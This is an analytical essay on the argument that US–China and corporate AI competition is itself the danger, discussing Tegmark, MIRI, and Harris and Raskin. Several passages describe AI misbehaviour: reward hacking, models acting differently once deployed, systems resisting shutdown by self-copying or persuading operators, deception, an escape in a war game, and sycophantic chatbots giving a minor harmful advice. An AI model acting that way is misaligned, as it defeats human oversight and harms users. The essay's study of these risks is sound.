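# The Argument That the AI Race Is Itself the Catastrophe

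## The AI race and how it is usually told

Technology companies in the United States and China are competing to build increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI). Politicians, executives and journalists commonly call this competition a race and mostly discuss who will win. A smaller group, including safety advocates, technology critics and some scholars, argues that the competition itself is the main threat because it pushes companies and governments to build systems that nobody can control, and that it therefore matters little who comes first. Opponents of this view think that racing carefully is the responsible course, and its supporters disagree about how much of a race is really under way.

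### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Narrow AI works in one domain, such as chess or reading X-rays. Some definitions of AGI are stricter. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a system that could do almost any task "better, cheaper, and faster than a person can". People disagree about how near AGI is, partly because definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that estimates have shortened quickly in recent years, that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it is already here.

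Superintelligence (or ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is AI far more capable than humans at almost every cognitive task. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap might be like the one between people and frogs or fieldmice, and they treat such a system as only a theoretical possibility for now. The word can now mislead people who follow the news, because President Donald Trump has tried to rename AI in general "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force that he announced in October 2026 is therefore a task force on AI. When he told reporters in December that whoever wins the superintelligence race wins, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ added an editor's note to its report, *Трамп назвал микрочип самой мощной техникой в мире* (2026), explaining that American officials use the word to mean AI.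 Writers on AI risk keep the older meaning, and much of the argument about the race depends on it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The worry arises because engineers train these systems instead of writing out the behaviour they want. Training often rewards a model for something that stands in for that behaviour, and a capable model may find a way to collect the reward that its designers never intended. Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which current models knowingly broke rules to do so. A model may also behave well throughout training for reasons nobody can see, then behave differently in use. The last step in the argument is that a sufficiently capable system has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or persuading its operators not to switch it off, because once switched off it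 can achieve almost none of its goals, whatever they are. None of these behaviours requires the system to be conscious or malicious.

How far anyone can reason from today's models to a superintelligence is another matter. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and whom Rendall and colleagues quote, found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. ("Misaligned" means pursuing goals other than the ones its makers meant to give it.)

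The remaining term, "frame", comes from the study of media. It means the angle from which a writer tells a story, which determines what readers see as the problem and the remedy. The competition frame describes AI development as a race between two or more companies or countries. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a similar definition when they searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019, counting phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik Moment" and "battle for talent" as examples of the frame. They also sorted the uses by whether the writer wanted to change the status quo, explain the world or criticise the frame. This distinction matters because readers can tell little about a speaker's position from the word "race" alone, which both a senator asking for money and a professor asking for a treaty may use.

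### The usual story

The AI race is usually described as a contest between rivals in which whoever reaches AGI first gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that the others can no longer resist. On this account, the danger is that a rival wins.

Trump gave a short official version of the usual account on 13 September 2026. When a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He treated the question of speed as a question about who is ahead. If the danger is that China wins, slowing down can only make things worse.

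The usual story depends mostly on the second of its three sentences. In most industries a competitor who arrives a few months late still does reasonable business. AGI could be different because it might do AI research. Each system could improve the next, producing what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of months might then grow until nobody could close it. TIME reports that some officials believe the leading country might find a way to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal. But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead before it matters. If the skeptics are right, coming second is damaging but survivable, and the usual story loses most of its urgency.

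Washington's written policy is looser than the three sentences. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, begins by declaring that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". But in a passage quoted by The Hill, its introduction says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. TIME found no mention in the plan of AGI or of losing control of superhuman systems. Contests over market share and technical standards are familiar, and a country can lose one without catastrophe. The stronger version of the race, in which the first to reach AGI takes everything, has come more from AI companies and strategists, although a congressional commission also proposed a crash programme for AGI in 2024.

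### The reversal

The AI race is usually told as a story in which one side or the other wins. Critics of that story say the race itself is the danger, whoever leads, and that everyone could lose. TIME wrote that the winner "might be neither the U.S. nor China, but rogue AI itself".

Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in a race between the superpowers: a rival might overtake you, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. States have faced the first two in every arms race. Loss of control is new, and the race makes it more likely because building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A government that fears its rival therefore has a motive to neglect safety. So one can think a Chinese or American victory would be very bad and still think the race is worse.

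In Paris, TIME watched twelve former government officials, academics and AI researchers play *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams representing governments decide how to spend limited resources on AI. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the main source of the most advanced chips. The teams distrusted one another and put their money into capability and none into safety research, even after the moderator warned them where this led. When the game reached 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure that it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone.

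This is thin evidence about the real world. The researchers who run the game believe that very powerful AI is coming soon and is probably dangerous, and they built that belief into the rules. They admit that the game is a flawed tool for prediction. The players' behavior before the ending is a little more interesting. The rules made catastrophe possible, but the players chose to neglect safety even though a moderator was telling them not to.

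One event can carry both stories. Suppose that a Chinese company releases a model as good as the best American one. An editor with the usual story in mind might write:

> China draws level with America in race for AGI

An editor who accepts the reversal might write:

> Race for AGI speeds up, and neither side knows how to control one

Both headlines describe the same facts. In the first, the problem is a lost lead, and the obvious remedies are more chips, more data centres and fewer rules. In the second, the problem is speed, which those measures would increase. The framing therefore affects which measures look like solutions, as well as the tone.

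### Two races that speakers run together

"The AI race" can mean competition between companies or between the United States and China. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and to be first with each new model. TIME reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which it equates to a dozen Manhattan Projects a year in today's money. The two governments compete for economic and military power.

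The race between companies is easier to demonstrate than the race between countries. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) claims that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies, and that the story of a race between America and China began as a fiction. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious. They say that China does not appear, at least publicly, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they warn that it may start if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Public statements are weak evidence of China's intentions, however. President Xi Jinping says that AI development should not be a "solo performance" by one country, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), but a country that is behind has its own reasons to call for sharing. The Hill also reported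 in 2025 that outside observers generally thought the White House was not exaggerating the race or its stakes.

The two races also overlap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed comparably to some of OpenAI's best, at a far lower cost by its own figures. This was a commercial challenge to OpenAI, but its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, presented it to the White House as a national one. He wrote that the American lead was narrowing and that the government should cut regulation so that democratic AI would prevail over AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar language from Google and describes how thoroughly the industry adopted the national-security framing when the government asked for comments on its plan.

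Discussion can also shift from the race between companies to the race between countries within a single news cycle. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, two of his leading competitors, publicly agreed. Trump responded the next day by talking about China.

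The distinction matters because each race needs a different remedy. Most of the leading companies work under one government, which can impose the same rules on all of them so that none falls behind by being careful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the tools: compulsory safety standards, inspections, audits, independent monitors, and profit-sharing arrangements so that companies lose less by coming second. Companies can also make promises to one another. The voluntary accord that Trump said AI executives had signed in late September 2026 is a weak example, since it leaves them largely to police themselves.

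No authority stands above the United States and China in the same way. In a race to the bottom, each party lowers its standards because the others do. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes stop such a race inside a country, but that stopping one between countries is much harder. It would take an agreement and some form of verification, so that each side could check that the other was keeping its word.

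Treating the race between American companies and the race between the United States and China as one makes a problem that Congress could address look like one that only Beijing and Washington could solve together. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in early 2025 that if America hobbled itself with unnecessary regulation, China would take advantage and win. That may be true of some rules, and a domestic law would not restrain a reckless laboratory abroad. But the strength of his argument depends on how close China is and how hard it is racing, which are questions of fact.

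### Four versions and three open questions

The argument that the AI race is itself the catastrophe comes in four main versions. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calls it a "suicide race", whose winner loses control of what it has built. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist and prominent critic of social media, calls it a "race to recklessness", in which competitors deploy AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Writers who draw on game theory describe a trap in which each party acts sensibly but all end up worse off. They call it a prisoner's dilemma or, after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, "Moloch". Scholars such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that the race between America and China is largely a story that interested parties promote, and that the story could bring about the contest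 it describes.

Tegmark's and Harris's warnings depend on the race being real, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that repeating the claim that there is a race is part of the danger. If he is right, a campaigner who says "suicide race" on television may add to the danger by spreading the belief that a race exists.

That makes it important to know whether mainstream news carries these versions, or whether only specialists discuss them while headlines present AI as a competition. It also matters how they affect the people who hear them. Someone who learns that competition is driving the world towards disaster might join a campaign, or might become fatalistic and believe that nothing anyone does can prevent it. The whole argument also depends heavily on whether there is a way out, such as a pause, a treaty or a ban on building superintelligence, because a government that believes the race is deadly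 but that nobody can stop it may decide to speed up.

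## The "suicide race" argument

### Where the phrase comes from

The first documented use of the phrase "suicide race" seems to be in an interview with Max Tegmark that the podcaster Lex Fridman released in April 2023, though Tegmark may have said it earlier. The two recorded the interview a few hours before Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. *Summary*, a listener's notes on the episode for the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that building AI rapidly before it is fully safe "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". Geoffrey Miller commented under the notes that the line was a compelling reply to people on Twitter who said that the United States must push ahead to avoid falling behind China. Tegmark has mostly used it for that purpose since.

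In a TIME essay published on 25 April 2023, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark wrote that the race to superintelligence is "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'" The title refers to a film in which celebrity gossip, lobbyists and denial thwart scientists' workable plan to deflect an asteroid. The essay recasts thirteen ways of dismissing the danger of superintelligence as remarks about the asteroid. The argument about China becomes "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". Tegmark replies that a six-month pause would not decide a contest between two countries, and that losing control to alien digital minds is at least as frightening as losing it to Chinese ones.

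The fullest version appeared by mid-October 2024 in Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars*. ("Hopium", a blend of "hope" and "opium", is slang for comforting delusion.) Tegmark was attacking a strategy that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called "entente". A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to countries that joined it. Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Tegmark replied that the strategy almost guaranteed a race with China, and that nobody would win it.

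In November 2024 he made the argument at the Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, he said that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control to this future machine species". This claim is stronger than the one in the TIME essay, which was qualified with "probably" and was about superintelligence rather than AGI.

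Tegmark's underlying claim has changed little since. In June 2025 he told an interviewer that people were much closer to working out how to build such systems than how to control them (Lifeboat Foundation, *Max Tegmark*, 2025). Later that year his institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### The argument step by step

Tegmark's writings and talks contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

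1. Superintelligence may come soon, because AGI may come soon and could quickly build something better than itself.
2. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, or how to make sure that it has the goals its makers intended.
3. Competitors in a race do not have time to find out, because whoever stops to do so falls behind.
4. So whoever builds it first loses control of it.
5. A superintelligence that nobody controls is as dangerous to the builder's rival as to the builder, so the rival loses too.

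In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. The United States built the atomic bomb first and for four years was the only country to have it. The bomb was terrifying, but it stayed under American control. A nuclear arms race can also kill everyone, but only if somebody fires the weapons, whereas in a suicide race finishing the weapon is enough.

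The last step needs some support, since an accident in one country usually does most of its damage there. Tegmark thinks this one would spread because a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would gather resources to pursue it and would have no reason to stop at a border. He compares humanity to the West African black rhino, which people drove to extinction. People did not hate the rhinos, but they were cleverer and had other plans for the rhinos' habitat and horns, and the rhinos could not have predicted what would happen to them.

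### If anyone builds it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, holds a stricter view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that building superintelligence with today's methods, or anything close to them, would most likely end in human extinction. MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave this view its best-known form in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

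MIRI gives four reasons: AI will not stop at the human level, a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

It supports the claim about the human level partly with the history of the board game Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of training, without seeing any human games. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can often give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Enlarging the human brain was harder for evolution because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

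Go is a favourable example, though, because its rules are fixed, every game has a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times. Scientific research and military strategy give much slower and vaguer feedback. The hardware comparison is better evidence that AI can pass the human level, but it does not show how fast that would happen.

The claim about wrong goals makes the builder's identity irrelevant. If nobody's training methods can reliably produce the intended goals, a well-meaning American laboratory and a brutal dictatorship would get much the same machine. *Should AI Be Open*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, makes an older version of the point. It proposes responding to the news that Dr. Evil was using a superintelligence by deciding to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have managed to control one.

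MIRI's argument also does not depend on a race. It would be just as deadly for a single company with no competitors to go ahead with today's methods. Competition makes things worse because it stops people waiting for better methods. Tegmark's argument depends much more on competition. In a clip from the Fridman interview, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he says he is very confident that companies will lose control of AGI if they build it very soon and as a black box that nobody understands, but "quite confident" that people could build powerful AI safely, though more slowly. He sees the race as the catastrophe because it takes away the time in which they might have done so.

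Both views leave room for action. MIRI thinks that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent the disaster, and Soares argued in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, that the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligence. The views differ on a cautious monopoly, such as one company or government far ahead of everyone else. Tegmark's argument leaves open that it might succeed if it took long enough, while MIRI's judgment would depend on what the monopoly had learned in that time.

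### Will it come soon?

In 2024 Tegmark cited forecasts that AGI would arrive sooner than previously expected. The forecasting site Metaculus predicted a weak form of AGI in 2027, and the heads of several AI companies, along with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought AGI likely within five to fifteen years. Company heads have an interest in making their technology sound powerful, but *The Hopium Wars* fairly replies that the academics do not, and neither do the employees who risked their stock options to warn about their employers.

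Some researchers reject the premise. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, calls AGI a convenient fiction in NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*. He worries more about a society that hands so much of its thinking to machines that little room remains for human excellence. If he is right that "AGI" does not name any one thing, the race may have no finish line. MIRI partly agrees, since it expects weaker systems to have an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. But uneven progress could still lead to superintelligence, and it might be harder to see when to stop.

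Tegmark says the date of AGI is irrelevant to his argument, which requires only that AGI arrive before anyone can control it. This makes the argument harder to refute with a slow forecast, but more dependent on the claim about control. If AGI is forty years away, researchers have forty years to work on controlling it, and Tegmark's confidence that they will fail looks much less justified.

Tegmark's argument also relies on AGI leading quickly to superintelligence, through the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s. In 2023 Tegmark cited a Metaculus estimate that this step would probably take less than a year. If it took ten years, the first company with AGI might keep control for a long time and use the system to study how to control its successors. The claim in Lisbon that whoever gets AGI first loses control leaves out this possibility.

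### Does nobody know how to control it?

The evidence here is better, at least on whether a proven method exists. Tegmark distinguishes control from alignment. Controlling a system much cleverer than its operators might involve mathematically verifying what it can do, while aligning it means giving it goals that match human interests and persist as it improves itself. He thinks most alignment work has trained language models not to say bad things rather than not to want them, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions. He expects the first AGI to be a language model combined with memory, databases and other software, and he thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun.

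He argues mainly by challenging anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system. If a company says it has a plan but is keeping it from competitors, he concludes that it is lying, since a company that lost the race would much prefer its rival's AGI to be under control.

The challenge is a good one, but the inference about lying is hasty. A company may keep its safety methods secret because it expects to win and sees no need to help its rivals, or because it thinks catastrophe is unlikely and treats those methods like any other trade secret. And the lack of a complete plan today does not show that nobody will have one in time. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* objected that only two of the examples in a paper Tegmark had cited on deceptive AI were evidence that AI will deceive people. The others included tests of what a model could do and cases in which nobody had tried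 to prevent deception. The commenter thought current training methods were mostly bad, but good enough if the problem turns out to be easy.

The argument depends heavily on that "if", and nobody yet knows how easy the problem is. The premise accurately describes what is known today, but as a prediction it is Tegmark's judgement, based on his research group's work on AI safety since 2017.

### Does a race leave no time?

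Tegmark's evidence in TIME is a list of precautions that AI safety researchers used to recommend: not teaching a powerful AI to write code, not connecting it to the internet, not letting outsiders build on it freely, and not starting an arms race. By 2023 the industry had ignored all of them. Tegmark did not think its leaders were villains. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both spoken publicly about the risks, but neither agreed to the pause. Tegmark's explanation was that no player can pause alone.

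Later events fit the argument fairly well. Amodei, whose strategy Tegmark had attacked in 2024, had wanted democracies to scale quickly, but by September 2026 he thought safety work was behind and was calling for a slowdown. However, he was himself a competitor, and two of his main rivals publicly agreed with him, so the pressure to keep quiet and keep going is not absolute.

Tegmark's account of China complicates the premise. In *The Hopium Wars* he writes that if the West races, this "virtually guarantees" that China will too. In Lisbon a few weeks later he said that the Chinese government had no incentive to race, because it likes its power and would lose it. Both can be true if the two governments misunderstand what they are racing towards. Beijing would race if it thought Washington was about to get a weapon it could control, but not if it thought Washington was about to lose control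 of one. So the suicide race, as Tegmark describes it, depends on at least one side believing something false, which is presumably why he calls the belief a delusion.

### Which premise carries the conclusion

The conclusion mostly depends on the claim that people will not learn to control superintelligence in time. If they do, the race is an ordinary arms race, though still a very dangerous one, since the winner may hold a decisive advantage. Tegmark points out that Amodei and other supporters of the entente expect AI far cleverer than people soon and accept that it could take over. They differ from him in predicting that they will keep control of it.

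The phrase can also mislead, because it assumes that the winner dies, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks that a careful American laboratory could control its AGI will not accept the description, and repeating it gives them no reason to. Tegmark in effect answers that the phrase summarises a case he makes separately. He says his opponents already grant that losing control is possible, and that they should show how they would avoid it, since they are the ones proposing to take the risk. The comparison with tobacco and asbestos companies, which played down the dangers of their products, serves the same purpose.

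This is a reasonable way to decide who should have to prove what, but it is not evidence for the claim in the phrase "suicide race" that control will fail.

### If losing control is only a risk

If the first builder of superintelligence had a one in ten chance of losing control, the race would be closer to a gamble than to suicide. The winner would probably keep control and might gain the decisive advantage usually expected from winning. A government that thought a rival's victory almost as bad as extinction might accept those odds.

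The same reader who criticised Tegmark's evidence on deception thought this was the real disagreement. He put Amodei's estimate of the chance of doom at 5 to 25%, and guessed that Amodei thought permanent authoritarianism much more likely, perhaps 50 to 75%, if nobody intervened. The second range is a stranger's guess about Amodei's beliefs, so the figures are unreliable, but it explains how two people could agree about the danger of AI and disagree about racing.

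Expert estimates are alarming, but they do not settle the matter, because most are far from certainty. Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, has said that 10% would be a reasonable figure to give governments for the chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years, and also that he thinks the risk is above 50%. In the survey Tegmark cites, half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) objects that being able to imagine something terrible does not mean it will happen.

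Tegmark objects to racing even if catastrophe is not certain. In his asteroid story, half of all astronomers giving a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to launch a deflection mission. He also compares AI with nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown regulators expect to be below 0.0001% a year. A 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence would be a hundred thousand times as high. He wants companies to meet a numerical safety standard before they build AGI. In 2025, *AI Firms Urged to Assess Risks to Prevent Loss of Control*, published by Improve the News, a site Tegmark founded, reported the argument that companies should have to calculate the percentage risk. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate this reliably for a system that does not exist yet, and under his standard that difficulty counts against building it.

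The asteroid comparison is imperfect because nobody gains by letting an asteroid hit the Earth, and no country falls behind by deflecting one. A government that gives up AGI loses whatever benefits AGI would have brought and may worry that a rival will keep developing it. Tegmark devotes most of his positive proposal to these two problems.

### Why Tegmark expects governments to step in

His answer to the lost benefits is "tool AI", controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as finding drugs or preventing road deaths. He told the Lisbon audience that AGI was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI*. Governments would allow any tool that met national safety standards. A company could sell AGI once it had shown that it could control the system, much as a drug company can sell a medicine once the Food and Drug Administration has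 approved it. Systems that might escape during development would have to meet the standards before anyone built them, as with laboratory work that could start a pandemic.

Part of the technical plan is less convincing. Tegmark suggested in Lisbon that people could specify a tool and have a powerful but untrusted AI write its code, along with a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people would not need to understand how the AI did it. The listener who took notes on the Fridman interview thought a similar idea too vague to be useful. A proof also shows only that the tool does what the specification asks, which may differ from what people want. And the AI writing the tools might have to be nearly as capable as the AGI the plan is supposed to avoid.

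He answered the worry about rivals by predicting, in Lisbon, that the United States and China would each impose safety standards on their own companies, without a treaty and out of self-interest. Countries regulate medicines and aircraft to protect their own people, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want one of its companies to build something that took power away from it. "They like their power", he said of the Chinese government. Once both had standards, the two governments would start to worry about North Korea or some other country building AGI, and would press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium lasting until someone had solved the control problem.

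Someone can accept the suicide race argument without thinking that the race must run to its end. If the winner would lose control too, stopping is in each country's own interest, and neither has to trust the other very much. Tegmark has always argued against resignation. In the 2023 essay he wrote that there is no better guarantee of failure than not trying. On the podcast Lever Time, he compared people who call AGI inevitable to Ukrainians deciding that they might as well surrender to Putin.

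The prediction has a weakness because governments will act on this interest only if they believe the premise about control. An official who thinks American engineers can control AGI will want them to build it, and will think standards that slow them down help China. The comparison with medicines does not help much here, because a country that approves a drug too slowly does not risk giving its rival a decisive advantage. Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who shared the stage with Tegmark, doubted the whole picture. He thought talk of killer robots and utopia was equally fake, and that AI would spread through society much as the internet had.

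Tegmark told TIME in 2023 that regulation was moving even more slowly than he had expected. By October 2026 the United States had still not taken the first step he predicted. It had only a voluntary accord with the AI companies, and Trump was still talking about staying ahead of China. The prediction had no deadline, so it may come true, but the people who would have to make it happen do not yet seem to accept that even the winner of the race would lose.

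## From "race to the bottom" to "race to recklessness"

Tegmark's suicide race ends with a machine that nobody has built yet, whereas Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin started with social media, which billions of people already used. They co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit known for criticising these platforms, and in 2023 they began to argue that AI companies were repeating the platforms' history faster. Neither man opposes AI as such, and Raskin also founded a project that uses it to decode animal communication.

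### Competing for attention

Harris explained his view of social media in June 2019, when he testified at *Optimizing for Engagement*, a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on persuasive technology. Facebook and YouTube are free to use and make their money by selling users' attention to advertisers. Attention is limited, so a platform that wants more has to take it from its rivals, or from users' sleep and time with friends.

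In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Harris described how the competition escalated. Designers first borrowed from slot machines by having users pull the screen down to refresh it, which might or might not bring up something new. Infinite scroll then removed the natural stopping point. Next came follower counts and "like" buttons, which made people crave attention from one another and return to check for it. After that, companies competed on prediction, using everything a person had watched and clicked to build a model of that person and find the video most likely to keep them watching. By 2019, Harris testified, recommendations drove 70% of YouTube's traffic.

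Harris called this a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", because each technique works on a less deliberate part of the mind than the last. No company can easily stay out of it. Photo apps with filters that make faces prettier hold attention better than apps without them, so a company that leaves filters out because it thinks they are bad for teenagers would lose teenage users. Harris made the same point about autoplaying videos in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He said every company uses them because it would otherwise lose users to one that did, and he thinks only a rule that applied to all of them would change that.

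The harm in this account comes from the product working as intended. A lonely or angry user who cannot stop scrolling is a success by the company's own measure. This part of Harris's argument is well supported, since the companies do not hide how they earn their money. His figures for the damage are less convincing. He told the senators that high levels of depressive symptoms among teenage girls had risen by 170% between 2010 and 2017, but many other things changed in those years. He also said that YouTube had recommended videos by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones 15 billion times, more than the combined traffic of four large news organisations. Viewers can ignore a recommended thumbnail, so the comparison makes Jones's audience look much bigger than it was.

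### "The A.I. Dilemma"

In January 2023, people working at AI companies called Harris and Raskin. Harris later told the podcast The Great Simplification that the callers said a big jump in capabilities was coming and competition between the companies was out of control. They wanted him to warn Washington and the public. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field and turned what they learned into a talk, "The A.I. Dilemma", which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. They recorded the best-known version shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

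In the talk, Harris and Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because the software that picks the next video is a simple form of it. Chatbots and image generators were the second contact. Raskin gave three rules:

1. When you invent a new technology, you uncover a new class of responsibilities. Nobody needed a legal right to privacy, he said, until manufacturers mass-produced cameras.
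2. If the technology confers power, it will start a race.
3. If you do not coordinate, the race will end in tragedy.

They expanded on the rules that April in the Center for Humane Technology's *The Three Rules of Humane Tech* (2023). They argued that no single company could solve the problem, but that AI developers were wrong to think they could not agree with their competitors on a safer pace.

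The third rule is too strong. Computers confer power, but the race to make faster laptops has mostly been harmless. A race ends badly when competitors can get ahead by hurting other people or putting them at risk, a trap Scott Alexander called Moloch.

Harris and Raskin thought that competition in AI was of this kind. They expected chatbot makers to rush to win the closest place in a user's life, in a "race to intimacy". ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook had taken four and a half years. Microsoft was building it into the Windows taskbar. Snapchat had just added a chatbot to an app popular with teenagers because, Harris said, it would otherwise lose to companies that did. Raskin tested that chatbot by posing as a thirteen-year-old who was going away with a man eighteen years older. It said the trip sounded fun and offered tips for making it romantic.

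Harris used the phrase "race to recklessness" in an NBC television interview with Lester Holt, four months after ChatGPT's release. He compared that release to a starting gun, after which every other company thought it had to deploy its own system or lose to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. "The race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness", he said, because companies could not move that fast and get it right. Microsoft told NBC it was important to make AI tools available, with guardrails, and Google said it did rigorous testing and ethics reviews. Harris did not believe companies could police themselves.

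OpenAI may have rushed to release ChatGPT for fear of losing to a rival that had not yet released anything. In *The race no one can win*, a 2026 Masters of Scale interview, Raskin said that Google already had something as good as ChatGPT and was holding it back. He said OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because Sam Altman had heard that Anthropic might release a model first. Raskin did not say how he knew this.

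### Who gets hurt

"Recklessness" describes a different fault from the one Harris found in social media, where companies make money by harming people with addictive feeds. When a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, the company gains nothing from the advice. It gains from releasing the chatbot early, though with more time it might have caught the problem.

Companion chatbots are closer to the addictive feed. In the 2026 podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, Camille Carlton, policy director at Harris and Raskin's Center for Humane Technology, said that they speak in the first person, are available all night, agree with users even when that is bad for them, and do whatever keeps the conversation going. The company gains data it can use to improve its models, while the user bears the harm. The Center is not a neutral observer, because it worked on legal cases over the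 deaths of two teenage boys, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who took their own lives after long involvement with chatbots made by Character.AI and OpenAI. How far the chatbots contributed to the deaths is a question for the courts.

Other harms fall on people who don't use the product. Raskin warned in 2023 that software could copy a voice from three seconds of audio, so a scammer could call parents in their child's voice. The parents might never have used AI. Harris made a similar argument in 2019, saying that social media harms even people who stay off it, because they share a country with voters who believe what it recommends. In all these cases, the people who run the company keep the profit and are fairly well protected from the damage. On The Great Simplification, Harris jokingly described a world in which Silicon Valley shipped only products that its own children used for eight hours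 a day. In that world, he said, the rule had solved about 90% of the problems with technology and children.

A superintelligence that escaped its makers would threaten their children as much as anyone else's, so loss of control would need no such rule. In their best-known comparison, Harris and Raskin cited the survey of researchers on human extinction that Tegmark also uses, and asked whether anyone would board a plane if half of its engineers thought it had a one in ten chance of crashing. If the danger is extinction, the engineers and shareholders are on the plane too, but the comparison obscures this because it is natural to imagine the public boarding and the company selling tickets, as in social media.

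This ought to make the AI race easier to stop, as Tegmark argues. A social media company still makes money from teenagers after it learns it is harming them, so its managers have to choose conscience over profit to stop, whereas AI executives would only have to want to survive. The analogy with social media therefore cannot explain why a race to extinction would continue. Either the executives think the risk is small, or they think a rival will take it whatever they do.

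Harris mostly blames the second belief. In *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), an interview published by The Singju Post, he said that industry leaders see AGI as a winner-take-all prize and fear that if they lose, someone with worse values will control their future. Job losses and security risks seem minor to them by comparison. Raskin compares the companies to racers heading towards a cliff who gain bigger weapons the closer they get. Each plans to reach the edge first, turn round, shoot the others and stop. He calls this the "Mission Impossible plan".

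Both men are relaying private conversations that outsiders cannot check, and the public evidence supports a milder claim. Raskin notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said they would slow down if enough others agreed. An executive who thinks this way may keep building for the reason Tegmark gave, that no company can pause alone.

Competition does not always force a release, though. Raskin credits Anthropic with withholding Mythos from the public in 2026 and giving it to about forty companies so they could start fixing security flaws in their systems. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding such flaws, so a public release would quickly have led to attacks on banks and hospitals, and everyone would have known whom to blame. Companies probably find it easier to hold back when the harm would be that fast and easy to trace. The damage that Harris attributes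 to social media built up over years, and people still argue about its causes.

### From chatbots to AGI

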